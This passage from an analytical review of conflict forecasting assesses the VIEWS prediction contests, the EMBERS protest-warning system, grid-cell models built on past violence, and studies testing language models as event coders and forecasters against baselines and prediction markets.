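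The thesis is an imperfect test of what news can add. The public topics start in 2010, so the model had fewer years of them to learn from. The published topic shares for past years come from the latest topic model, which was also trained on later articles, so a little information from the future may have entered the test. Zakotianskyi also chose the length of the tuning period partly by its score on the test years. These last two faults would tend to raise his scores.

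Zakotianskyi also tried to improve on topics by using more of the text. He used a language model to convert each monthly country summary in the International Crisis Group's CrisisWatch into a long list of numbers. The forecasts did not improve significantly. He attributes this to the size of the dataset, about 20,000 summaries, which is small for a neural network. The summaries also cover only about 80 countries a month, and presumably leave out many of the peaceful countries where a hard onset would come as a surprise.

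## Live forecasts and prediction contests

Almost all the scores so far come from tests on past data. Live forecasts are stronger evidence because nobody can fit a model to months that have not happened yet. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) say that scoring forecasts of the future helped them separate "illusions of predictability", which come from fitting a curve to the past, from signals that really reduce uncertainty.

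Contests also make forecasts easier to compare, because every team predicts the same outcome by the same deadline. In ordinary studies, each team picks its own target, years and baseline, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.85 in one paper is better than 0.80 in another. But a contest scores only a few months of live forecasts, so one unexpected war can decide the ranking.

### VIEWS and its first contest

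VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, makes separate forecasts for fighting that involves a government, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. Its early models gave the probability of violence. A new model, presented in May 2022, forecasts the number of deaths (ViEWS 2022).

The VIEWS team held its first contest in 2020 because existing models were good at predicting that wars would continue but poor at predicting changes. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the rules. Fifteen teams sent in 17 entries by 30 September 2020. Using data no later than August, they forecast the change in deaths from conflicts involving a government, for each African country or grid cell, from October 2020 to March 2021. They also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019 to give the organisers more cases to compare.

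The target was the change in the logarithm of the number of deaths, which measures proportional growth. A rise from 100 deaths to 270 counted about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. The organisers added one to every count because zero has no logarithm, so a rise from no deaths to ten counted slightly more than a rise from ten to 100.

A committee of outside experts ranked the entries by mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between the forecast and actual changes. The committee set aside a second score, devised by the organisers, that added a penalty for getting the direction wrong. That score favoured the no-change baseline, because the version the organisers had announced treated a forecast of zero as both a rise and a fall, and so never penalised it.

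The table lists the entries that bear most on the value of news. A lower error is better.

| Entry | What it used | Result for October 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ettensperger | An average of tree-based models with different sets of predictors | First for countries (error 0.656) |
| Mueller and Rauh | Past violence and news topics | Second for countries (0.732) |
| Attinà, Carammia and Iacus | VIEWS data and GDELT events | Some large errors for countries, mostly forecasts that were too high |
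| Oswald and Ohrenhofer | VIEWS data and Wikipedia traffic | Slightly worsened the average of all country entries |
| Malone | Past violence only | Among the two most useful additions to the average of country entries |
| Chadefaux | Past violence only | Among the two most useful additions to the average of country entries |
| D'Orazio and Lin | Past violence only | First for grid cells (0.025), poor for countries |
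| Radford | A short list of predictors | Second for grid cells (0.031) |
| Brandt and colleagues | VIEWS data and ICEWS event counts | Mixed gain from the event counts |

Mueller and Rauh's second place is the best result for news text in a live test. Their entry had a lower error than all three country entries that used only past violence, but it also used past violence. In *Using Past Violence and Current News to Predict Changes in Violence*, they report that the model relied largely on a country's conflict history and that the text helped with rare outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. To measure what the news added, the committee would have had to score the same model live without the text.

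Event counts did less well. Brandt and colleagues added 20 years of monthly ICEWS counts to a neural network that made forecasts for grid cells. The counts clearly improved the model's squared error, but not its score on a measure that covers the whole range of forecast outcomes. Oswald and Ohrenhofer tested Wikipedia page views as a sign of public interest and page edits as a sign of controversy. Only views of a country's page improved the forecasts.

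D'Orazio and Lin used software to search automatically through many possible models. For grid cells, the version that used only past deaths won, doing better than one that added the most useful VIEWS predictors. The same approach worked badly for countries, which suggests that information other than past deaths matters more at that level.

An error of 0.656 means that the winning forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The committee found that some, but not all, of the country and grid-cell entries had a lower squared error than the no-change baseline. Vestby and colleagues, who made grid-cell forecasts, reported that the baseline had a lower squared error than all their models. They still preferred one of their models because it was better at identifying where violence changed, though it also produced more false alarms.

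In November 2020, during the live months, fighting broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and more than 1,300 people died there in a single month. The teams disagreed about Ethiopia, and an average of all their forecasts, weighted by past accuracy, pointed to a decline in violence. It also pointed to a decline in the Central African Republic, where violence rose in December over a former president's attempt to run for office again.

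If a country had ten deaths in August and 1,300 in one of the contest months, a team that forecast no change would have a squared error of about 23. Spread over roughly 54 countries and six months, this one miss would add 0.07 to the team's average error, which is close to the 0.076 by which Mueller and Rauh trailed the winner.

The live ranking was close to the ranking for 2017 to 2019. Mueller and Rauh came first for countries in the earlier period, with Ettensperger second, and the top two for grid cells were the same in both periods. This supports the earlier finding that careful tests on past data give a fair idea of live performance. The two periods differed more in which entries added something the others lacked, which the committee judged by removing one entry at a time and checking how much worse the average of the rest became. The entries with Wikipedia and GDELT data did best on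 this measure for 2017 to 2019, while Malone and Chadefaux, who used only past violence, did best in the live months. Six months are too few to tell whether the earlier result was partly luck.

Averaging all the entries produced better forecasts than a typical entry but worse ones than the best entry. Vesco and colleagues took the gain as evidence that the models had captured different parts of the problem.

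### The second contest and a very simple rival

The organisers of the second contest asked teams for a range of possible death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. For each case, teams submitted 15 to 1,000 possible tolls, drawn in proportion to how likely they thought each was. Germany's foreign ministry paid for the contest, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries.

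Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. Judging by the summaries that Hegre and colleagues published, only one entry used news text. It came from the team behind conflictforecast.org and combined news topics with conflict history. GDELT and ICEWS do not appear in any of the summaries. Many teams used only the record of past deaths and looked for better ways to turn it into probabilities.

The organisers supplied several simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero deaths, and another repeats the last observed number. A third, called Conflictology, treats the death tolls of the past 12 months as equally likely outcomes for each future month. If a country had nine months without deaths and then months with 4, 10 and 30, Conflictology gives a 75% chance of no deaths and about an 8% chance of each of the other three tolls. For a grid cell, it also uses the tolls of the neighbouring cells. Weather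 forecasters have long used the same kind of benchmark.

The organisers added Conflictology after the contest had begun, so they did not treat it as a mark that teams had to beat. Drauz and Becker had independently proposed the same idea in their entry. PRIO (2025) reported that as of February 2025 Conflictology led the live ranking for both countries and grid cells. The entry by Randahl and Vegelius was close behind for countries. Their model assumes that a country moves between a few defined conflict states and simulates many possible paths through them.

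The entry that used news therefore scored worse than a benchmark that needs no news and almost no computing. This result was interim and could have changed in the last months of the contest. PRIO (2024) set up a public dashboard that updates the scores monthly using UCDP's provisional counts, and the organisers planned a full evaluation after the contest.

Conflictology's lead is also weak evidence about warnings of new wars, since, like the no-change baseline, it always forecasts peace for a country with no recent deaths. It can still rank first because the main score, the CRPS, measures errors in numbers of deaths, and the largest wars dominate the average. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the difference between the forecast and the actual number of deaths. Forecasting 4,000 deaths in a month when 5,000 people die therefore adds 1,000 points of error, the same as forecasting peace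 where a new war kills 1,000 people. A model gains more from slightly better forecasts of a few huge wars than from predicting a small outbreak.

For their contest entry, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) first estimated the chance of any deaths in a grid cell, then the range of possible death tolls if there were deaths. They used all the data that VIEWS provided, including geography, population and climate. For 2018 to 2023, their models beat the simple benchmarks on three scores with very few exceptions, but by tiny margins.

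Mittermaier and colleagues made artificial forecasts with known amounts of error and scored them in the same way. Their results suggest that a tiny difference in score can reflect a sizeable difference in quality, because more than 99% of the cases are zeros that nearly every model gets right. When they ranked the models country by country, the benchmarks did better where there was no violence, while the new models were clearly ahead in countries and years with some violence.

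### EMBERS and daily warnings of protest

The largest live test of forecasts from news and social media was of EMBERS, a system that predicted protests rather than wars in ten Latin American countries. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the system had been issuing forecasts since November 2012, and the non-profit MITRE scored them independently.

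EMBERS ran around the clock and gave a city and a day for each forecast, whereas ICEWS forecast trouble by country and month or quarter. EMBERS collected news, blogs, tweets, food prices, exchange rates, and event records from ICEWS and GDELT. Several models used these sources to issue warnings. One looked for announcements of protests. Another started with a few protest words on Twitter and learned which new words appeared with them, which is how it detected protests over a toilet paper shortage in Venezuela. A separate program merged the warnings and removed duplicates.

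Each warning stated the date, the city, the group protesting and the type of protest. The evaluators compared it with events in the Gold Standard Report, the hand-made list of protests that Wang and colleagues also used for their audit. A warning earned up to one point for each detail, so a perfect match scored 4. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports the following results.

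| Measure | Result at month 12 | Result at month 24 | Result at month 36 | IARPA's target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Average match score (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Probability score | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

These are good results for a system that had no access to the outcomes, and EMBERS narrowly missed only two of its final targets. But the measures are more lenient than they look. Lead time runs from the warning to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened. Under the rules, a warning could count even if EMBERS issued it after the protest, as long as the report had not yet appeared.

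The matching rule was also lenient. At the end of each month, a program paired warnings with events in the way that gave the highest total match score. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so a warning about Caracas or São Paulo had many events it could match. The comparison with a simple baseline therefore matters more than the precision itself. Muthiah and colleagues' baseline issued warnings at the rate protests had occurred in the previous three months. In 2013, EMBERS had almost twice as many perfect matches as this baseline. But that number also depends on how many warnings a system issues, so a comparison of precision and recall would be more convincing.

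EMBERS's strength came largely from reading announcements of protests. Muthiah and colleagues reproduce a warning of a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. Its sources included an article from the day before, and its summary mentioned a march to the interior ministry planned for the 18th. During the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, the model that looked for planned protests produced about 68% of the warnings. Unions and parties have to publish a time and place if they want thousands of people to come. Armed groups have good reason to hide their plans, so the system's lead time on protests does not carry over to forecasts of war.

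Traditional media turned out to be more useful than social media for early warning. When the team removed Twitter and other social media, lead time rose by 30% and precision by 79%, while recall fell by 33%. Without the news and the other sources, lead time fell by 55%. Muthiah and colleagues explain that calls for protest often appear in traditional media, while social media carry daily chatter. (A rise of 79% is possible only if precision started below 56%, so they must have run this comparison with looser settings than those behind the 87% in the table.)

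EMBERS missed the start of the Brazilian protests, which began over an increase in bus fares, but it forecast their growth and spread. Two later failures came from problems recognising dates. In March 2015, around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, and EMBERS predicted far fewer events than occurred. The team had recently switched to new date-recognition software and adapted it to Portuguese by translating the Spanish rules, which did not work well. In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014 but not its scale or the individual cities involved. Protesters on Twitter had written the date as "#1Dmx", which the program could not read.

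The team tested whether EMBERS did more than forecast routine protests by looking at months when some type of protest was far more common than recent patterns implied. EMBERS had higher recall than the baseline for these months too. This is encouraging, but a baseline built on the previous three months will almost always miss a sudden surge, and recall doesn't count surges that EMBERS forecast but that never happened.

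### Five crises

People often judge forecasting systems by whether they foresaw a famous crisis. Five obvious test cases are Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the war in Sudan from April 2023, the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in Russia in June 2023, the attack on Israel and the war in Gaza from October 2023, and the Iran war of February 2026. None of them began during the live months of either VIEWS contest. The site conflictforecast.org was publishing live forecasts when all five began, but two of them were never the kind of event it aimed to predict.

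| Crisis | Type of violence | Would a forecast of violence inside countries cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, February 2022 | Invasion of one state by another | No |
| Sudan, April 2023 | Army against a rival armed force, after years of violence | Yes, as an escalation |
| Wagner mutiny, June 2023 | Brief armed revolt in a country already at war abroad | Only through any deaths it caused |
| Israel and Gaza, October 2023 | State against an armed group, after years of violence | Yes, as an escalation |
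| Iran, February 2026 | War between states | No |

Conflictforecast.org does not forecast wars between states, so the wars in Ukraine and Iran are not evidence for or against its model. VIEWS includes wars between states in its count of deaths from conflicts involving a government. But its work before 2022 centred on Africa, and its models have had few wars between states to train on.

Other forecasters do claim to have foreseen the invasion of Ukraine. Anshu Roy, the head of the Silicon Valley company Rhombus Power, told The National (2023) that its system had forecast an invasion months in advance, using many kinds of data, including business transactions near Russian bases. This is the company's own account, given after the invasion, and the public could not check the forecast. US officials were also warning of an invasion in late 2021, so the system's forecast would have to be compared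 with their warnings. According to the same report, conflictforecast.org's method showed a surge in Russian discussion of conflict before the annexation of Crimea in 2014. That finding is retrospective, since the site did not exist yet.

The National reports that in April 2023 the conflictforecast.org team noticed an unusual rise in discussion of military activity in Russian media. After the Wagner mutiny in June, one of the researchers said the rise might have been a sign of it. The link is uncertain because Russia had been fighting a major war for over a year, which gave its media many other reasons to write more about the military. The rise was also a change in one news topic, not a published probability of an armed revolt. As with Leetaru's dips in tone, its value as a signal depends on how often the same topic rose as sharply and no revolt followed.

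Sudan and Gaza fit the target better, but a high forecast for either would be weak evidence that a model can predict escalation. Both places had recent deaths, so any model that accounts for the conflict trap would rate them as dangerous every month. A better test is whether the forecast number of deaths rose clearly in the months before the escalation. A forecast that repeated the past year's death tolls would have been far too low in both cases, as the average of the contest entries was for Tigray.

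ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of violent events, not deaths, so it could predict a month's total fairly closely and still give little idea that a single day would be exceptionally deadly. Schincariol notes that CAST shows users which variables lie behind each forecast. This makes it easier to see whether a warning rests on anything beyond recent violence.

Even a complete list of what each system published before the five crises would not settle which one is best, because it would leave out the forecasts for countries that stayed peaceful. Suppose one system gives each of 100 peaceful countries a 1% risk of war, another gives each a 5% risk, and war breaks out in one of them. The first system's forecasts are better overall, since 1% matches the rate at which war occurred. A standard measure, which adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome,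 gives the first system 0.99 and the second 1.15, where lower is better. Someone who looked only at the country that went to war would think the second system was five times better and miss that it had overstated the risk across the whole group.

### The standard set by past violence

The strongest recent results for grid cells come from models that use only the record of past deaths. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that forecasts up to 36 months ahead for Africa and the Middle East. Von der Maase compares the task to predicting the next frames of a film. Each month is an image, each pixel is a grid cell, and the pixel's brightness represents the number of deaths there. The network processes the images in order and learns how clusters of violence persist, spread and fade.

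Researchers had to describe these patterns by hand for earlier models, for example with the time since the last death or the number of neighbouring cells with fighting. HydraNet learns its own descriptions. It jointly forecasts fighting involving governments, fighting between other groups and attacks on civilians, because places at risk of one are often at risk of the others. For each, it gives a probability and an expected size. It also repeats every forecast many times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

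Von der Maase held back the last 36 months of data for testing and reports better results on all six tasks than earlier VIEWS models, which used many more kinds of data. He suggests that past deaths are such good predictors because they stand in for things that nobody measures month by month in each place, such as a collapsing ceasefire or the breakdown of local authority. He thinks news text is hard to use at this scale because most articles deal with national events.

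Schincariol's ShapeFinder model reaches a similar result in a way that is easier to follow. It first marks zones where people have died in the past 12 months. It then searches the historical record for zones where violence had a similar shape in space and time, and bases its forecast on what happened next. To compare two patterns of deaths, it treats them like piles of earth and calculates how much one would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. Two conflicts can therefore match even if one is more spread out or lasts longer. Users can look up the past cases behind each forecast.

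ShapeFinder forecast deaths more accurately than the VIEWS ensemble, which uses many other variables. In the Kenya-Somalia example, VIEWS predicted high death tolls in 19 cells and ShapeFinder predicted them in eight, while only seven cells had them. This is one example, chosen by Schincariol, and a close count does not mean that every cell was right, but it shows how much of the imprecision in the VIEWS map came from the method rather than a lack of data.

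Both models have been tested only on past data, so their accuracy in live forecasting has yet to be shown. Like all models built on past violence, they are also poorly suited to predicting first outbreaks. ShapeFinder starts from zones with recent deaths, so it presumably forecasts zero for a district that has been quiet for years. HydraNet could in principle learn to predict violence spreading from a neighboring area, but its data contain no warning when a peaceful country breaks down from within. To improve on these two, a model that adds news would have to match them in places already at war and predict some of the first outbreaks they miss, without raising so many false alarms that it loses its advantage.

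## Language models as readers and forecasters of conflict

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can read news reports directly, without a verb dictionary or a fixed list of topics. To forecast conflict, some researchers have a language model turn reports into event records and feed these into an ordinary forecasting model. Others ask the language model itself how likely violence is. A language model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

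### Turning reports into events

Earlier coding programs needed a dictionary or labelled examples, but a researcher using a large language model can describe each type of event in the prompt and ask which one fits. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, cite a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT beat paid crowd workers by 25 percentage points at labelling political texts.

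Muki and Owolabi's own study tested much smaller models on Nigeria and Cameroon. They took 1,000 ACLED records per country from 2020 to 2024, gave each model the short description in the record, and asked for one of ACLED's six event types. Four are general models that anyone can download, released between 2023 and early 2025. The other two are existing models that Muki and Owolabi trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

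| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles in Cameroon labelled as violence against civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 79% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 65% | 18.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 76% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 79% | 4.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT (further trained) | 94% | 97% | 0.6% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (further trained) | 96% | 97% | 0.3% |

The general models mostly erred by labelling battles as violence against civilians. Gemma did this with 62 of the 339 battles in Cameroon, but labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians as a battle. Event counts from such a model would make a war between two armed groups look like a campaign against the population. The models given further training made few errors of either kind.

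The high scores of the further-trained models probably overstate how well they would code raw news. An ACLED description covers one event that a researcher has already picked out and summarised, whereas coding raw news also requires finding the events and discarding repeats. The two models also learned from ACLED's own descriptions, so they may have learned its style as well as its definitions.

Muki and Owolabi also looked for bias towards governments. In Nigeria, all six models labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians much less often than events involving other groups. The gap was 31 percentage points for AfroConfliBERT, which Muki and Owolabi treat as a severe bias. But AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97% of the 1,000 events and differed on at most 28. With about 500 events in each group, those 28 labels could change the gap by no more than about six points,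 so at least 25 points must come from ACLED's own labels.

A better test is to take only the events that ACLED recorded as violence against civilians and measure what share of them each model recognised. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised such violence by state forces 22.5 percentage points less often than violence by other groups. The gap was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4 points for AfroConfliBERT, and the latter could be due to chance. Some general models therefore understate state violence, but further training removes most of the gap.

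The wording of a report also affected the labels. Muki and Owolabi inserted loaded phrases into descriptions and counted how often the label changed. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21% of 114 cases, compared with 4% for neutral edits. The most striking result was a 67% change for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, but that was only four cases out of six. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. But if newspapers start to use harsher language about the same kind of fighting, a model this sensitive could record a rise in attacks on civilians that did not happen.

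Muki and Owolabi cite a 2025 study by Steinert and Kazenwadel, which found that models' answers about conflict events vary systematically with the language and framing of the description. This is a particular concern in a country like Cameroon, where the press publishes in both French and English.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers divide up the task. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, coded statements about China from the government websites of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Such texts often contain several positions. In one 2024 meeting, for example, the British foreign secretary promised China cooperation, competition and challenge. Their system first separates the individual acts and identifies who did what to whom, then labels each act in further steps. This was more accurate than asking for everything in a single prompt.

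Ma and colleagues' records also include details that CAMEO mostly omits, such as the government's stated motive and whether a measure is intended, planned or complete. Forecasters could use a measure's status to separate a vague threat from a troop deployment that has begun. However, the records come from official texts, and news reports from a war zone are less orderly.

### What a model remembers and what it reads

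A language model can draw on two kinds of information to make a forecast. The first is what it learned from the books, articles and web pages in its training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. The second is what the researcher supplies with the question, such as recent news or a table of ACLED events. When a program looks up the material to supply, this is called retrieval.

Such forecasts are hard to test mainly because the model may have learned the outcome in training. If a model's training data ends in December 2023 and a researcher asks it to forecast violence in Israel for October 2023, a high probability would show only that the data covered the 7 October attack. A fair test therefore uses only questions whose answers became known after the training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training is not enough, according to research cited in *When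 AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

A model's training cutoff is not always known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, whose developer gives April 2026 as the cutoff, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose developer gives June 2026. The developers of the other models tested state no date, so the researchers had to estimate the cutoffs.

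Retrieval can also reveal the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a question about whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. A search tool returned a summary written in October 2025, stating that the deadline had passed and that the answer would have been yes. A model given this summary could score well without forecasting, even if its training had ended long before the deadline.

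Outdated training data can also make forecasts worse. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model's notes treated the 2024 election as still to come. A model forecasting live events would face the same problem, because the world keeps changing after training ends.

### Memory against supplied data

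Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, compared language models' forecasts from memory with their forecasts from supplied data. They tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, both first released in 2023, on Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. For each of 59 months between 2020 and 2024, the models had to predict escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, as well as the number of deaths. When forecasting from supplied data, the models received a summary of news found through GDELT, GDELT's average tone and Goldstein scores, and ACLED's weekly death counts for the previous 12 weeks.

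From memory, GPT-4 chose the right label for Sudan in 75% of months, but its precision and recall were exactly what it would get by giving every month the same label. With the supplied data, its accuracy fell to 73%, but it correctly identified some of the months with less common labels. Its F1 score, averaged so that each label counts equally, rose from 0.21 to 0.33.

The effect on death toll forecasts differed between countries. GPT-4's average error fell from 218 deaths a month to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran. It hardly changed for Sudan and rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The model was given the last 12 weeks of deaths, so it could have improved just by predicting similar numbers. Nemkova and colleagues did not compare its forecasts with a no-change baseline, so the news summaries may have contributed little.

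Some of the published figures also seem to be copying errors. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical in both experiments to four decimal places, and Llama 2's results for Israel from memory repeat GPT-4's results with supplied data. Nemkova and colleagues did not separate the months before and after each model's training cutoff, so the models' training data may have covered some of the wars they were forecasting. Such coverage should have raised the scores from memory, but they were mostly poor. A model can presumably learn from its training data that a war took place but not in which months it got worse.

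Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) were more careful about dates in *MIRAI*. They built 705 questions from GDELT's records for November 2023. Each question gives two countries and a day, and the model has to list the types of event, in CAMEO codes, that GDELT recorded between them. The model can write short programs to search a database of earlier events and articles, but it cannot see anything from that day.

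Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in September 2021, so it could not have been trained on reports about the test month. The scores below are F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the detailed CAMEO subcategories.

| What GPT-3.5 Turbo could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory only, answering at once | 3.5 |
| Memory only, reasoning step by step | 10.5 |
| News articles | 5.4 |
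| GDELT events | 26.9 |
| Both | 29.6 |

Event records improved forecasts far more than news did, probably because the answer is a list of CAMEO codes. A model that sees which codes came up between two countries last week can repeat them. The main comparisons do not include a simple program that does this, so it is hard to tell how much the model added beyond repetition. Material conflict was among the easier classes to predict. Ye and colleagues explain that it tends to continue for long periods between the same countries, which a no-change baseline also assumes.

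In one of their examples, the news misled the model. The Australian prime minister visited China in November 2023, and the two sides agreed to ease tensions. The model therefore forecast diplomatic cooperation for 18 November, but GDELT recorded criticism and accusations. The example also shows that the questions are about day-to-day press reports, which may have little to do with whether a war is coming.

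Ye and colleagues compared models on 100 of the questions. GPT-4o (2024) scored 32.6, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) 30.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo 27.9 and the much smaller Mistral 7B 6.6. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to December 2023, so it could have included reports from the test month, while GPT-4o's ended in October. GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4o, which suggests that any such reports helped it little on questions this detailed. All the models are now more than two years old.

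### Countries that the models treat as always at war

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked whether language models know less about wars that get little press coverage. For each of 22 countries, Nemkova divided the number of English-language articles in GDELT by the number of ACLED events. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29.

Nemkova then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, whether deaths over the next 30 days would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The answer was yes in 132 of the 660 test cases. Nemkova compared the models with a program that always answers yes and a logistic regression that uses 11 facts about the most recent 30 days, such as total deaths and their trend, but not the country's name.

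| F1 (maximum 1) | Little coverage, 7 countries | Medium coverage, 11 countries | Heavy coverage, 4 countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3, country and dates only | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3, with event counts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
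| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with little coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting.

The design makes this almost unavoidable, because a model given only a country's name and a date has no other information about months after its training data ends. Nemkova did not separate cases by training cutoff, but the test covered the last 30 of 74 months, so it began around September 2023. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so nearly all its test cases came after the cutoff.

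The comparison in the experiment with event counts was also unequal. The models had to predict whether deaths would rise by 30%, but they received no death counts, only three monthly counts of events from before the 30 days that the regression could see. Nemkova accepts that better data might have helped. The results are a good reason not to trust a model's forecast from a few numbers, but they don't show that a model would fail with the same information as the regression.

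The link to press coverage is also doubtful. Llama's results imply that it answered yes every month for Ukraine and Sudan as well, and Ukraine had the most articles of any country in the data. Llama may simply predict escalation in any country it associates with war. Where coverage was thin, the regression's precision was 29%, only slightly better than the 25% from always answering yes.

### The Iran war as a test

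The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 was too recent for the models of the time to have learned about in training. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what might happen next. They put these to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5, all current models in March 2026. For each moment, they gave the models the most recent articles from a pool of news published before it. The pool grew from 158 articles on the eve of the war to 1,787 by the last date.

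On 27 February all the models' answers treated open war as a serious danger. Several included the argument that the United States had sent so many forces that it could hardly withdraw them without losing credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the talks then under way in Geneva and rated it possible that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy, while Claude rated this much less likely. Once the war had started, the models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics. Their forecasts also shifted from a short conflict to a long one.

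Li, Li and Zhou intended the study mainly as a record of how the models reasoned, not as a scored contest. As evidence of forecasting skill, it has the same weakness as Leetaru's charts of the Arab Spring. All the dates mark important turns in the crisis, so the study doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms. One question for 27 February also mentions the announcement of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign, which gives the models a strong hint.

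Some later news may also have reached the models. An answer that the study dates to 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline places on 3 March. One possible cause is that news sites update articles without changing the original date. Filtering by date alone will not catch these updates, so researchers who collect old web pages need to check for them.

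### Comparisons with betting markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 63.5 cents can therefore be read as a probability of 63.5%. In July 2026 the Hungarian weekly HVG reported that AI was becoming smarter than Polymarket's bettors. The article, Bedő (2026), *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* ("How many refugees will come, where will there be war?"), supports this with the case of Vico Technologies, a forecasting company. It takes the case from a newspaper column, Financial Times' *Is the world becoming more predictable?*

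On 19 February 2026, Vico's system gave an 89% chance of a US attack on Iran by 31 March, while Polymarket's price implied 63.5%. The attack came nine days later, though HVG reports six weeks. Vico was closer, but one success is weak evidence of accuracy without the company's forecasts of attacks that did not happen. Vico claims an overall Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) below 0.15. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, but the score depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

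Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, giving them only the question and no news. On questions settled after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always giving the average rate of yes answers. The smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 2024, did no better than this baseline, and some did worse.

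The study is less useful for conflict than its size suggests. Only 34 of the later questions concerned geopolitics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but a few unexpected outcomes could produce that difference. By the study's own dates, three of the four Claude models also had cutoffs after June 2025, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Only Opus 4.1, with a March 2025 cutoff, had a clean test, and it did best. Li, Li and Cong did not compare the models with market prices, so their results cannot show whether the models beat the bettors.

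Market prices keep responding to news until the question is settled, while a model without access to news has no information from after its cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the last market price before that model's cutoff. If nobody had placed a bet by then, it uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% by default and easy to beat.

Prediction markets are a good but imperfect standard. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million questions from four forecasting sites. Events happened about as often as forecast, so those given a 30% probability happened about 30% of the time, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

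A $269 million Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026 shows how the wording of a question can matter. US special forces entered the country on 3 April in a rescue operation. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), traders concluded that the operation did not count, and the price fell to 0.2 cents on 8 April. The contract settled as yes the next day, so a model that followed the market would have been badly wrong.

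### Comparisons with human forecasters

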